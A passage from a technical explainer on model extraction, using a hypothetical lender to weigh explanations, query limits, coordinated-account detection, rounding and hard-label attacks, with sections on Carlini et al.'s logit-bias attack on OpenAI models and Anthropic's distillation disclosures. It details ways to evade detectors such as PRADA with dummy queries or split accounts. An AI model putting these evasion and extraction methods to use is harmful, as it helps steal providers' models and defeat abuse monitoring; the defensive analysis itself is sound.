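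A lender can check any explanation by changing the model, keeping the data the same, and noting which parts of the explanation change. Parts that stay the same whichever model is used reveal nothing about the model. The others might help an attacker, and the lender can measure how much only by running an attack designed to use them.

By this test, Magara and her co-authors haven't shown that feature attributions are safe either. They tested whether a ranking helps AUTOLYCUS choose which features to change, but not whether an attacker could use the numbers themselves, although a linear model's attributions can reveal its weights exactly. To test counterfactuals, the lender should use attacks built for them, such as DualCF, Counterfactual Clamping or the tree reconstruction attack.

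Counterfactuals may still add little to the final copy if the attacker can make many requests. For the lender's two-feature rule, 22 labels are enough to recover the boundary almost exactly. With only five labels, the attacker could narrow one boundary point to a range of about $6,250, while a single exact counterfactual under Euclidean distance would give her the whole line. The marginal leakage is large at five requests and close to zero at 50, so a lender that tested only at 50 would miss it.

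### Explanations that don't come from the service

An owner alarmed by the results might stop offering explanations. Whether that helps depends on how the attacker gets explanations. Oksuz and his co-authors distinguish five ways.

| How she gets the explanation | Example at the lender | What removing the explanation page does |
|---|---|---|
| The service gives it to her | She asks what she should change | Stops it |
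| She derives it herself | She queries many similar applications and fits a simple model | Doesn't stop it |
| Someone else's report reaches her | A refused applicant posts her advice online | Stops new reports only |
| She has privileged access | A contractor uses the lender's debugging tools | Doesn't stop it |
| The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model | The lender releases a simplified decision tree | Doesn't recall copies already released |

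Explanations that attackers compute themselves are the easiest to overlook. LIME and some versions of SHAP need only predictions, so anyone who can query the model can run them. An attacker who does this sends more queries, because she must submit each altered input that the service would otherwise have evaluated internally. She can avoid the extra queries by first training a rough copy of the model and explaining the copy, but the explanations will then include the copy's errors. The review by Oksuz et al. includes an attack on image classifiers in which explanations the attacker computed herself gave her part of the advantage that the service's explanations did.

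The lender should therefore add a run in which the explanation page is closed and the attacker produces her own explanations. Without it, the test can overstate how well withholding explanations protects the model. In CUTPURSE's results for logistic regression on the crop data, withholding the edges cut AUTOLYCUS's fidelity from 80.4% to 39.5%, but an attacker who computed her own edges reached 82.3%.

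A separate run should test what an attacker can learn from other people's reports. If refused applicants post their reports on a forum, an attacker can collect points on the boundary without sending any requests, so a query limit won't prevent it. The lender can simulate this by giving the tester 50 or 100 old reports before she starts.

### How the results can mislead

A low fidelity may mean that the interface is safe or that the attack is weak. When AUTOLYCUS changed only the top-ranked feature, its copies of a logistic regression on the Adult data never exceeded 77% fidelity. When it changed the top five, its best copy of the same model reached 95% after 1,000 queries. The lender has reason to adjust the attack before trusting the result if the curve flattens early, barely rises above the copy trained without requests, or jumps when the lender tries a different method. *Do Defenses Against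 LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six attacks on language models at 1,000 queries each, and none came first on every measure. One attack had the lowest fidelity, but its copies solved tasks nearly as well as any other attack's, so a test with one attack and one measure could easily miss the more serious threat.

Reporting only the best run makes an attack look more reliable than it is. Magara and her co-authors say that the AUTOLYCUS results come from the most faithful of many copies, chosen on the same data used to report fidelity. The AUTOLYCUS paper describes training 50 copies per dataset of queries and reporting averages over repeated experiments. Both accounts could be true if the averages cover only the best copy from each experiment. A headline figure far above the mean of the runs is a warning sign. An attacker can't use the lender's test data to choose her best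 copy, but she can use answers she has set aside. The lender should let her do that, then report the fidelity of the copy she picks along with the mean and range of all the copies.

Using one data split can make a result look more certain than it is. If the lender trains one model and attacks it from ten sets of starting records, the ten results may agree closely, but their average may change by several points when the lender retrains the model on a different sample of its data. The result for the deployed model matters most, but retraining shows whether that result is likely to hold after the next update.

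A small test set also adds uncertainty. The breast cancer test set had 85 records, so a single disagreement changed fidelity by 1.18 points. If the lender measured 90% fidelity on 85 applicants, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 3,500 applicants.

If some of the attacker's records were also in the target's training data, she has an advantage that a stranger wouldn't have. The copy trained without requests will probably look surprisingly good, and fidelity should fall when the lender removes the shared records and repeats the test. The attacker's own estimate of fidelity can also be wrong. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, attackers whose images were simpler than the target's tended to overestimate their copies, and those with more complex images tended to underestimate them. The lender should therefore measure fidelity on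 its own test set.

Testing only on typical applicants can hide what a copy has missed, as it did with the surrogate that ignored debt. A copy with this problem has high fidelity on typical applicants and much lower fidelity on uniformly drawn ones. How the lender should interpret that gap depends on what it set out to protect. The gap may not matter to a competitor, but it would matter to someone looking for unusual applications that the model wrongly approves.

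## Limiting the number of queries and detecting coordinated accounts

If a test extraction succeeds after 1,000 requests, the service can set its limit below 1,000. How much this helps depends on what the service counts and how many accounts one attacker can open.

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given period, such as 20 a day. A lifetime cap limits the total number of requests and never resets. Both apply to each account separately, so an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts unless the service checks that each account belongs to a different person. A website without logins can count requests only by IP address or browser cookie, and an attacker can change both in seconds.

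### What to count

Suppose the lender allows 20 requests per account per day, and its income slider shows a new decision at every position. If the lender counts each drag as one request, someone can work out the whole rule from two drags at different debt levels, using a tenth of the daily allowance. If it counts every position, an honest applicant uses up her allowance in the first 1% of her first drag. The lender can avoid both problems by showing a decision only when she releases the slider, and counting each release. It needn't count a return to a setting she has already tried, since she learns nothing new from it.

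Batch requests cause the same problem. If a loan broker can upload a spreadsheet of 1,000 applicants, the service has to count each row as a query.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that "one query" isn't a consistent unit, because answers also differ in how much they reveal. The lender could count more revealing answers as more than one query. Its closest counterfactual gives a boundary point that would otherwise take eleven labels to find, so that answer could reasonably count as at least eleven queries.

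Limiting how far a user's queries can differ from her verified record restricts which queries she can make but doesn't limit their number. For example, a lender could check an applicant's income and debt against documents, then let her change each by at most $20,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $40,000 could then test incomes from $10,000 to $50,000 and debts from $20,000 to $60,000.

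This doesn't protect the lender's rule. The boundary is a straight line, so the piece inside her permitted range, from (4, 2) to (5, 4), determines the rest. She could find those two points with 17 labels, fewer than the 22 she needed with the full slider, because each search covers a shorter range. If the lender allowed changes of only $10,000, the best application she could try would be an income of 4 and a debt of 3, which the lender refuses. That limit would keep her from finding the boundary, but also from learning how to get the loan.

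The query limit better protects a model whose boundary bends often, because an attacker would need verified applicants in many parts of the input space.

### What a limit costs an attacker

An attacker can save time by using more accounts, so it is convenient to measure effort in account-days (one account used for one day). At 20 queries per account per day, collecting the 22 answers that reveal the lender's line takes two account-days. The 1,000-query counterfactual attack by Aïvodji and colleagues takes 50, such as one account for 50 days or 50 accounts for one day.

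Attackers who have no suitable images use far more queries to copy an image classifier. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to turn random noise into inputs on which her copy and the target disagree. She then trains the copy on the target's answers to those inputs. To improve the generator, she needs to know how the target's output changes with each pixel, which she normally has to estimate by sending the target slightly altered images.

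*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) attacks a service that returns gradients as explanations. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, each explanation contains 30,720 numbers, while a plain prediction contains ten. After 20 million queries, copies of the target model made with gradients were 92.3% accurate and copies made without them were 80.6% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the target. Oksuz and his co-authors report that the attack without gradients needed 20 million queries to reach 81.13% accuracy, while MEGEX needed 2.5 million.

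This eightfold reduction in queries may not hold elsewhere. The attack without gradients had reached 88.1% in its original paper, well above what Miura and colleagues obtained when they repeated it. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, gradients made no difference, and both attacks reached about 92% after 500,000 queries. The query totals also leave out failed runs. The researchers restarted whenever a copy was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to make those queries too.

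An attacker who has suitable images needs far fewer queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested such an attack. The attacker obtained the model's labels for 8,000 images like those in CIFAR-10, then trained her copy on these and another 8,000 images that she never submitted. The copy was 91.7% accurate, about as accurate as MEGEX's copy after 20 million queries.

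| What the attacker copies | Answers | Account-days at 20 a day | Accounts under a lifetime cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's line, from labels | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| A 50-tree COMPAS forest, from restricted counterfactuals | 148 | 8 | 2 |
| A linear model with 20 features, from labels | 220 | 11 | 3 |
| A small neural network, from counterfactuals | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| A CIFAR-10 classifier, with similar images | 8,000 | 400 | 80 |
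| A CIFAR-10 classifier, with gradients but no images | 2,500,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| A CIFAR-10 classifier, with neither | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

Query limits hardly protect linear models and small forests. To stop one person from collecting 22 answers, the lender would need a lifetime cap of 21, and two friends could still split the queries between them. If the page also gives exact advice and lets her lock a feature, she needs only two answers. A cap low enough to prevent that would make the tool useless to honest applicants.

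For a small neural network, a limit of 20 queries a day slows an attacker down, but a patient one can still collect enough answers with a single account. A lifetime cap works better because waiting doesn't help. A daily limit can still be useful if the lender changes its model often, since an attacker who needs 50 days may end up combining answers from two different models.

Limiting the number of queries seriously hinders attacks that need millions of them. Charging for queries would do much less. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, 2.5 million would cost $1,250. But only attackers without suitable data need that many queries. Someone copying a loan model can often invent plausible applicants from published statistics, which is much easier than inventing realistic photographs.

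### Detecting an attack from its pattern

A service can also check whether an account's queries look like an attack. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector of the same name, which measures how far each new query lies from the account's earlier ones. For ordinary users, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who makes new inputs by changing old ones in fixed steps keeps producing the same few distances.

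For each new input, PRADA finds the nearest earlier input that received the same decision and records the distance. To save memory, it compares new inputs only with a selection of earlier ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances don't follow a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the owner chooses.

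The researchers tested PRADA on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. On the digits, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Both attacks began with 100 real images and then switched to altered ones, so PRADA detected them 20 and 30 queries after the switch. A third attack began with 5,000 random images, and PRADA detected it after 5,560 queries, with no false alarms in any of these tests.

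An attacker who is detected early can still have a partly accurate copy of the model. In the strongest attack on the digit classifier, a copy trained on only the 100 real images already scored 82.9% for agreement with the target, and it would have reached 97.9% after 102,400 queries.

Attacks were harder to detect with the traffic signs. With a threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms, PRADA missed one attack completely, because the distances between the attack's altered images happened to resemble those between real ones. With a threshold of 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for one group of honest users, simulated cars that sent 30 pictures of the same sign as they approached it. For the other honest users, it raised false alarms on 0.1% of blocks of 50 queries.

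An honest applicant using a slider behaves much like the simulated car, sending a series of nearly identical inputs, often at equal steps. A detector like PRADA could easily mistake her for an attacker. It would also miss the attacks that matter most for simple models, because it doesn't calculate W until it has more than 100 distances, and the applicant who needs 22 answers would have finished long before then.

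Attackers can also disguise their queries by adding dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normal. The PRADA paper estimates that an attacker would need three to ten times as many dummies as there were queries in the original attack. For example, an attack with 1,600 queries on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies. These are minimum estimates, because the researchers calculated suitable distances without creating the images. When they tried to create some with simple methods, PRADA still detected the attack.

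Later attacks avoid detection without dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that sends ordinary photographs from an unrelated dataset, and to two data-free attacks. PRADA flags a mixture of real and altered inputs, which an attacker who sends only real photographs doesn't produce.

Detecting an attack doesn't protect the model by itself, as Oliynyk and colleagues note, so the owner must still decide how to respond. PRADA suggests blocking the account or returning the second or third most likely answer instead of the correct one. If a lender's model can only approve or refuse, returning the second most likely answer would tell a refused applicant that the lender had approved her, so a lender couldn't responsibly do this to someone who might be honest.

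### Making suspicious queries expensive

A service can also slow a suspicious user down without refusing her or giving her wrong answers. Dziedzic and his co-authors make users solve a computational puzzle before they can read each answer, and make the puzzles harder for users who seem to be learning too much about the model. The service sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes the string's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, begin with a given number of zeros. With k binary zeros, this takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution by calculating a single hash.

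To set how much work an account must do, the owner trains 50 or 250 separate models on parts of its data and compares their answers to each query. An answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the models agree, and a lot if they disagree. The service estimates how much each answer reveals, adds up the estimates for each account, and compares the total with an honest user's expected total after the same number of queries. The work required grows exponentially with the difference.

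The results for CIFAR-10 show which attackers this slows down:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user with typical images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with similar images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
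| Attacker with generated images | 20,000,000 | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the attack with unrelated photographs 174 times slower. But they slowed the attacker who used similar images by 24%, about as much as the honest user, and she made the most accurate copy with the fewest queries. The method detects inputs that look unusual to the model, and her images didn't. Also, 24 hours on one computer isn't a serious obstacle, especially as an attacker can divide the puzzles among several machines.

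Dziedzic and colleagues assumed that an honest user sends typical inputs in random order, but an applicant using an interactive tool to find the income she needs will send many inputs close to the decision boundary. Separately trained models are most likely to disagree there, so her privacy cost would probably rise faster than the method predicts. She might also be using an old phone, which would solve each puzzle more slowly than an attacker's server.

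### Splitting queries across accounts

The most serious objection to these defences is that an attacker can open more accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. PRADA doesn't test accounts with 100 queries or fewer, so an attacker could split a 1,000-query attack evenly across ten accounts without being tested. Aïvodji and colleagues raise the same objection to query limits, and add that an attack with few queries can look like normal use.

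Splitting queries across accounts also makes the puzzles easier. The experiments multiplied the work by 1.0075ˣ, where x is the account's excess privacy cost. An excess of 1,000 on one account multiplies the work by about 1,760. If the attacker spreads the same excess over ten accounts, the work on each is multiplied by only about 2.1. Dziedzic and his co-authors reply that the service could set the difficulty separately for each query, so that using more accounts would not reduce the work. They left this version for future research, and it would still do little against an attacker whose queries look typical.

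The most direct defense is to verify identity. If the lender checks official documents, an attacker needs a real person for each account. With a lifetime cap of 100 queries per account, a 1,000-query attack would take ten people, which is inconvenient but possible for a competitor willing to pay them. The 20-million-query attack would take 200,000 people. The check also burdens honest users, because some want to know whether they have a chance before they give a lender their documents.

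Pooled budgets give one allowance to accounts that share something, such as a payment card, device or network. A pool based on payment cards should affect few honest people, but one based on networks could make everyone in a library or on the same mobile provider compete for 20 queries. The lender could also set a budget for the whole service, but a small attack would use little of it. If 500 applicants a day send ten queries each, a 1,000-query attack raises traffic by 20% if it takes one day, but by only 0.4% a day if it is spread over 50 days. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose and lock everyone else out.

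To link accounts by behaviour, the lender could look for signs that one person controls them, such as shared cards and devices or questions that fit together. In a tree reconstruction attack, for example, the ranges that the attacker's accounts request would adjoin without overlapping, while honest applicants' ranges would overlap haphazardly. This sign seems promising, but researchers don't appear to have tested either it or pooled budgets against extraction.

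### What AI developers have disclosed

The best evidence on account splitting comes from companies that sell access to language models. In its February 2026 post on the distillation of its Claude models, Anthropic broke down the 16 million exchanges by laboratory:

| Laboratory that Anthropic accuses | Exchanges | What the campaign targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
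| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These exchanges were spread over about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

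Anthropic linked accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and sometimes through information from other companies that had seen the same activity. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The prompts were also a clue, because a request for expert data analysis looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

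Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on the account types that attackers exploited most, such as those for education and start-ups. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was running, but the campaign still exceeded 13 million exchanges, which suggests that detection at this scale is better at identifying who is responsible than at preventing the copying.

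These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, in a post that also argues for export controls on chips. The post doesn't report how many legitimate accounts the detectors flag, so it is better evidence that large account networks exist than that behavioural detection is accurate.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent, or up to about 860 per account. A daily limit of 20 per account would have limited 3,500 accounts to 70,000 exchanges a day, but would also have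 made the service useless to many paying customers.

An attacker copying a loan model looks for its decision boundary, and once she has found it, further answers add nothing. A laboratory that distils Claude, by contrast, collects long worked answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It wants that model to become better at coding or reasoning and doesn't need it to agree with Claude on every input, so there is no number of answers at which the copy is complete.

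For the lender, the number of accounts in these campaigns matters more than the number of exchanges. An attacker who could open 24,000 accounts on a service that allowed each account 20 queries a day could send 480,000 queries a day. At that rate, the MEGEX attack would take less than six days, and the 20-million-query attack about six weeks. A limit that seems safe against an attacker with one account may not be safe if opening accounts is cheap.

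The lender would also have less evidence linking the accounts. Huge numbers of repetitive prompts exposed the distillation campaigns. Fifty accounts that each submit 20 plausible loan applications show few signs of coordination unless they share a payment card, a device or an address.

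## Making the answers less detailed

If a service can't stop one person from collecting many answers, it can still try to make each answer reveal less. The lender could show a rounded score, a band such as "unlikely", or only the decision. It could also round the income it recommends, or give a reason without an amount.

The table shows what the applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $40,000 would see in each case. The last column gives the number of answers that reveal the lender's line, 2 × income − debt = 6.

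| Kind of answer | What she sees | What she can no longer tell | Answers an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1.799% | Nothing | 3 |
| Rounded score | 2% | Whether a small change helps | 3, for a line within about $550 |
| Band | "Unlikely" | Whether a change helps, unless it moves her to another band | About 22 |
| Label | "Refused" | How close she is | 22 |
| Exact counterfactual | "Earn $50,000" | Nothing | 2 |
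| Rounded counterfactual | "Earn $50,000", rounded up | Whether a slightly lower income would do | 2 for a rough line, 18 for a precise one |
| Direction | "Earn more" | How much more | 22 |
| General reason | "Income too low" | Which change would be enough | About 22 |

Directions and general reasons can't raise the number above 22. Only refused applicants receive them, so a page that shows one also reveals the decision, and an attacker can always treat the answer as a label.

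### Rounded scores

With exact probabilities, the applicant recovered the lender's rule from three answers. If the page rounds to whole percentages, the same three queries return 2%, 12% and 5%. Converting them with z = ln(P/(1 − P)) gives −3.892, −1.992 and −2.944 instead of −4, −2 and −3. Solving the three equations then gives the line

1.899 × income − 0.947 × debt = 5.800.

For a debt of $40,000, this line puts the required income at about $50,500, when the true figure is $50,000. For debts up to $100,000, it is off by at most about $550. Rounding to the nearest 10% would hinder her more, because two of the three answers would become 0%, which has no finite z. She would then have to ask about applicants closer to the boundary.

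Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regressions, which extend logistic regression to three or more outcomes. They rounded the probabilities to between two and five decimal places and repeated their equation-solving attack. Rounding to four or five places made no difference to the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. With two or three places, the copies were less faithful but still much better than copies made from labels alone.

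Rounding protected some decision trees better, because the attack on trees uses the confidence value to recognize a leaf. Leaves with values of 0.8731 and 0.8734 look identical after rounding to three decimals, so the attacker can miss the split between them. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees. On the other two, trained on tax patterns and the importance of emails, rounding didn't weaken the attack until only two decimals were left. Rounding the confidence values did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

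For neural networks that classify images, *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimals stopped none of the attacks it compared, and the best copies became slightly more accurate on average. With one decimal, the paper's own attack grew weaker but still succeeded.

Removing the scores altogether forces an attacker to send many more queries. When Tramèr and his co-authors could see probabilities, they copied softmax regressions perfectly with 260 queries on average. With labels alone, they needed about 26,000 queries to make copies that agreed with the target on more than 99.9% of inputs. For neural networks with one layer of 20 hidden units, 5,410 queries with probabilities gave more than 99.9% agreement, while 108,200 queries with labels gave about 99%.

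These copies therefore took 20 to 100 times as many queries when scores were hidden. Hiding scores also keeps an honest applicant from learning whether the lender refused her narrowly or by a wide margin. She would learn nearly as much from whole percentages as from exact probabilities, but rounding would barely protect a linear model.

### Copying neural networks from labels alone

Recovering a neural network's actual weights is also much harder from labels than from scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) used raw outputs to attack an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Attacks that use only labels have so far recovered much smaller networks.

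Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack that can in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy from labels. They report that the attack takes several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. However, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) points out that their demonstrations covered networks with at most four hidden units. Such networks can still have many parameters if they have many inputs, because each unit in the first layer has a weight for every input. The earlier attack's computing time also grew exponentially. The newer paper's method keeps both the queries and the computing time polynomial, so they grow much more slowly as networks get larger.

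These attacks target ReLU networks, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. The boundary bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then follows one flat piece until it bends. She measures the slope on each side of the bend by changing one feature slightly and finding how much another must change to return to the boundary. She can combine measurements from many bends that belong to the same unit to work out its weights, except for their sign. She then finds the sign and moves on to the next layer.

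In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found an exception. A unit that is on for almost every input hardly ever causes a bend, and a single unit like this can stop the attack. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They solve this by estimating the unit's weights from bends that units in the next layer cause.

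In September 2026, the same researchers completed the whole attack on trained networks using nothing but labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe the only earlier complete demonstration as an attack on an artificial network that nobody had trained. Their own targets had 784 inputs, ten possible outcomes and 16 units in each hidden layer:

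| Training images | Hidden layers | Label queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The networks with four hidden layers have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 labels for each parameter. At 1,000 queries per second, copying one of them would take two months, and copying one with six hidden layers would take more than three years. The attack used nearly all its queries to find bends. The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so they don't show how often the copies would agree with the targets on real pictures.

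The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, that she can submit any real numbers, and that the target computes with high precision. A loan form that accepts income only in steps of $100 violates the second assumption. She could still find roughly where the boundary lies, but probably couldn't measure its slope precisely enough to tell one unit from another.

Recovering the model's weights takes billions of queries, and few attackers need the weights. A lender worried about competitors should plan for an approximate copy, like the ones Tramèr and his co-authors made from about 100,000 labels. Hiding the scores increases the number of queries needed to make such a copy but doesn't prevent copying.

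### When rounded advice reveals an exact point

Suppose the lender tells refused applicants what income they would need at the debt they entered, rounded up to the next $5,000. Rounding up means that anyone who follows the advice gets the loan. If the lender rounded to the nearest $5,000 instead, someone who needs $51,500 could aim for $50,000 and be refused again.

The true requirement is $30,000 plus half the debt. The applicant doesn't know this, but the page lets her edit her debt, so she tries $43,000 and then $53,000. The advice rises by one step, from $55,000 to $60,000, so it must jump once somewhere in between. She searches for the jump in steps of $100:

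| Debt she enters | Income she really needs | Advice on the page |
|---|---|---|
| $43,000 | $51,500 | $55,000 |
| $53,000 | $56,500 | $60,000 |
| $48,000 | $54,000 | $55,000 |
| $50,500 | $55,250 | $60,000 |
| $49,200 | $54,600 | $55,000 |
| $49,800 | $54,900 | $55,000 |
| $50,100 | $55,050 | $60,000 |
| $49,900 | $54,950 | $55,000 |
| $50,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |

After seven more queries, she knows that an income of $55,000 is enough at a debt of $50,000 but not at $50,100. The boundary therefore passes through that income and a debt of $50,000, to within one step. The advice jumps each time debt passes a multiple of $10,000, because another $10,000 of debt adds $5,000 to the required income. A second search at a very different debt gives her the whole line after 18 answers, four fewer than she needed with labels.

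Coarser rounding hardly helps. If the lender rounded up to the next $20,000, the jumps would be $40,000 of debt apart, and each search would take nine further queries instead of seven. But an honest applicant might aim for an income nearly $20,000 higher than she needs. Doubling the rounding step doubles the applicant's largest possible error and adds only one query to the attacker's search.

Rounding gives different people different safety margins, whereas a robust counterfactual adds the same margin for everyone. The attacker finds the decision boundary by looking for the point where the margin from rounding drops to zero. To prevent this search, the lender would have to make the inputs coarse as well, for example by accepting debts only in steps of $10,000.

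Even then, she could make a good approximate copy from two answers. At debts of $0 and $100,000, the page recommends incomes of $30,000 and $80,000. She doesn't know how much rounding added to each figure, so she subtracts half a rounding step, $2,500, from both and draws a line between the results. Her line is $2,500 too low everywhere, but for incomes and debts spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, her copy matches the lender's decision 97.5% of the time.

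### Vague reasons beside exact decisions

The lender could leave out the amount and just advise the applicant to raise her income or reduce her debt. An attacker learns almost nothing from this advice, because an attacker would have guessed it anyway.

Showing the main reason for a refusal reveals more. One way to choose the reason is to compare the applicant with an average one, who might have an income of 6 and a debt of 3, in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant's income is 3 below average, which lowers her score by 2 × 3 = 6 points. Her debt is 1 above average, which lowers it by 1 point, so the page shows income as the main reason. If she raises the debt on the form above 9, the page shows debt instead, because at 9 both factors lower her score by 6 points.

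If she knows the averages, she can conclude that 3 units of income count as much as 6 units of debt, so income has twice the weight of debt. She needs about ten answers to find the switch on a debt slider with 1,000 steps. She can then find a point on the boundary with another binary search, which uses eleven labels and brings the total to about 21 answers.

With labels alone, the attacker would have needed 22 answers, so removing the reason would make her collect just one more. In general, making explanations vaguer can raise the number of answers an attack needs only to the number needed by the best attack that uses labels alone. For a linear model with 20 features, that is about 220 answers.

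This can still be worthwhile if the page would otherwise give exact counterfactuals, which can reveal the same model in 21 answers or fewer.

But vague advice also makes honest people harder to tell from attackers. An applicant who reads "earn more" beside an income slider will probably try several incomes until the decision changes.

### How language model providers restricted their outputs

The makers of language models have faced a similar choice between two features that reveal more together than separately. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a list of perhaps 2,048 hidden numbers. Its final layer multiplies that list by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage,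 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

The attack works because 100,000 scores that come from 2,048 hidden numbers can't vary independently. Once an attacker has the scores for 2,048 different prompts, the scores for any further prompt are a combination of the earlier ones. She can find how many hidden numbers there are, known as the model's width, by counting how many sets of scores are independent. A standard matrix decomposition then gives her the final layer, except that she can't tell how the model mixes or scales the hidden numbers.

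OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores, but two options let an attacker reconstruct them. One returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens by up to 100. The attacker used a large bias to push four tokens into the top five, beside one that was already there. She then subtracted the bias to find how the five scores compared, and repeated this until she had covered the vocabulary.

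Recovering ada's final layer took fewer than 20 million queries and cost about $4. Recovering babbage's cost about $12. Finding only the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its final layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do it.

They also measured how well the attack works when the interface reveals less:

| What the interface allows | Queries for each token's score | Precision of the recovered scores |
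|---|---|---|
| Any bias, with five log probabilities | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| A bias of 0 or −1, with one log probability | 1 | 6 bits |
| Any bias, with no log probabilities | 3.7 | 18 bits |

In the last row, the attacker sees only which token the model chooses. She adjusts the biases until the choice changes, much as the applicant moves the income slider until the decision changes. Without any numbers in the output, she needed about 15 times as many queries, but she could still recover the scores quite precisely.

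After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't say what each company changed, or what the attack cost afterwards. It suggests letting customers use either option but not both in the same request, which it estimates would make the attack ten times more expensive. By that estimate, recovering babbage's final layer would cost about $120 instead of $12, which wouldn't deter a competitor.

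Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks in the paper, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Carlini and his co-authors suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not use, which would let customers keep some of that control.

The prices apply to models on sale in January 2024, and OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage. Providers can change these options at any time, so anyone assessing a current interface needs to test whether it accepts a logit bias, returns log probabilities, and allows both in one request. The attack also reaches only the final layer, and the researchers see no obvious way to extend it because the earlier layers are not linear.

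A lender could apply the same restriction to its own page, where the slider is like logit bias and exact scores are like log probabilities. It could show an exact score for the applicant's real details but only a decision for the values she tries on the slider. She would still learn how close she came to approval, and an attacker would need many verified applicants to collect enough scores.

### Truthful reasons that apply to few people

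A service can also make a reason narrower rather than vaguer. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) do this in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* with a method called FaithfulDefense, which works on decision sets. A decision set is a list of rules, each made of one or more conditions. A lender using a decision set refuses any applicant who meets every condition of at least one rule.

Imagine that one of the lender's rules refuses everyone with an income below $30,000, and that 200 past applicants fit it. Quoting the rule to one of them would reveal the decision for all 200. FaithfulDefense adds other conditions that are also true of that applicant, so that the explanation applies to fewer people. The method has four steps:

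1. If the model approves the applicant, return only the decision.
2. If an explanation that the service has already given to someone also fits her, return that one again.
3. Otherwise, take a rule that refuses her and list the other conditions that are true of her.
4. Add a limited number of those conditions, chosen so that as few past applicants as possible fit the result.

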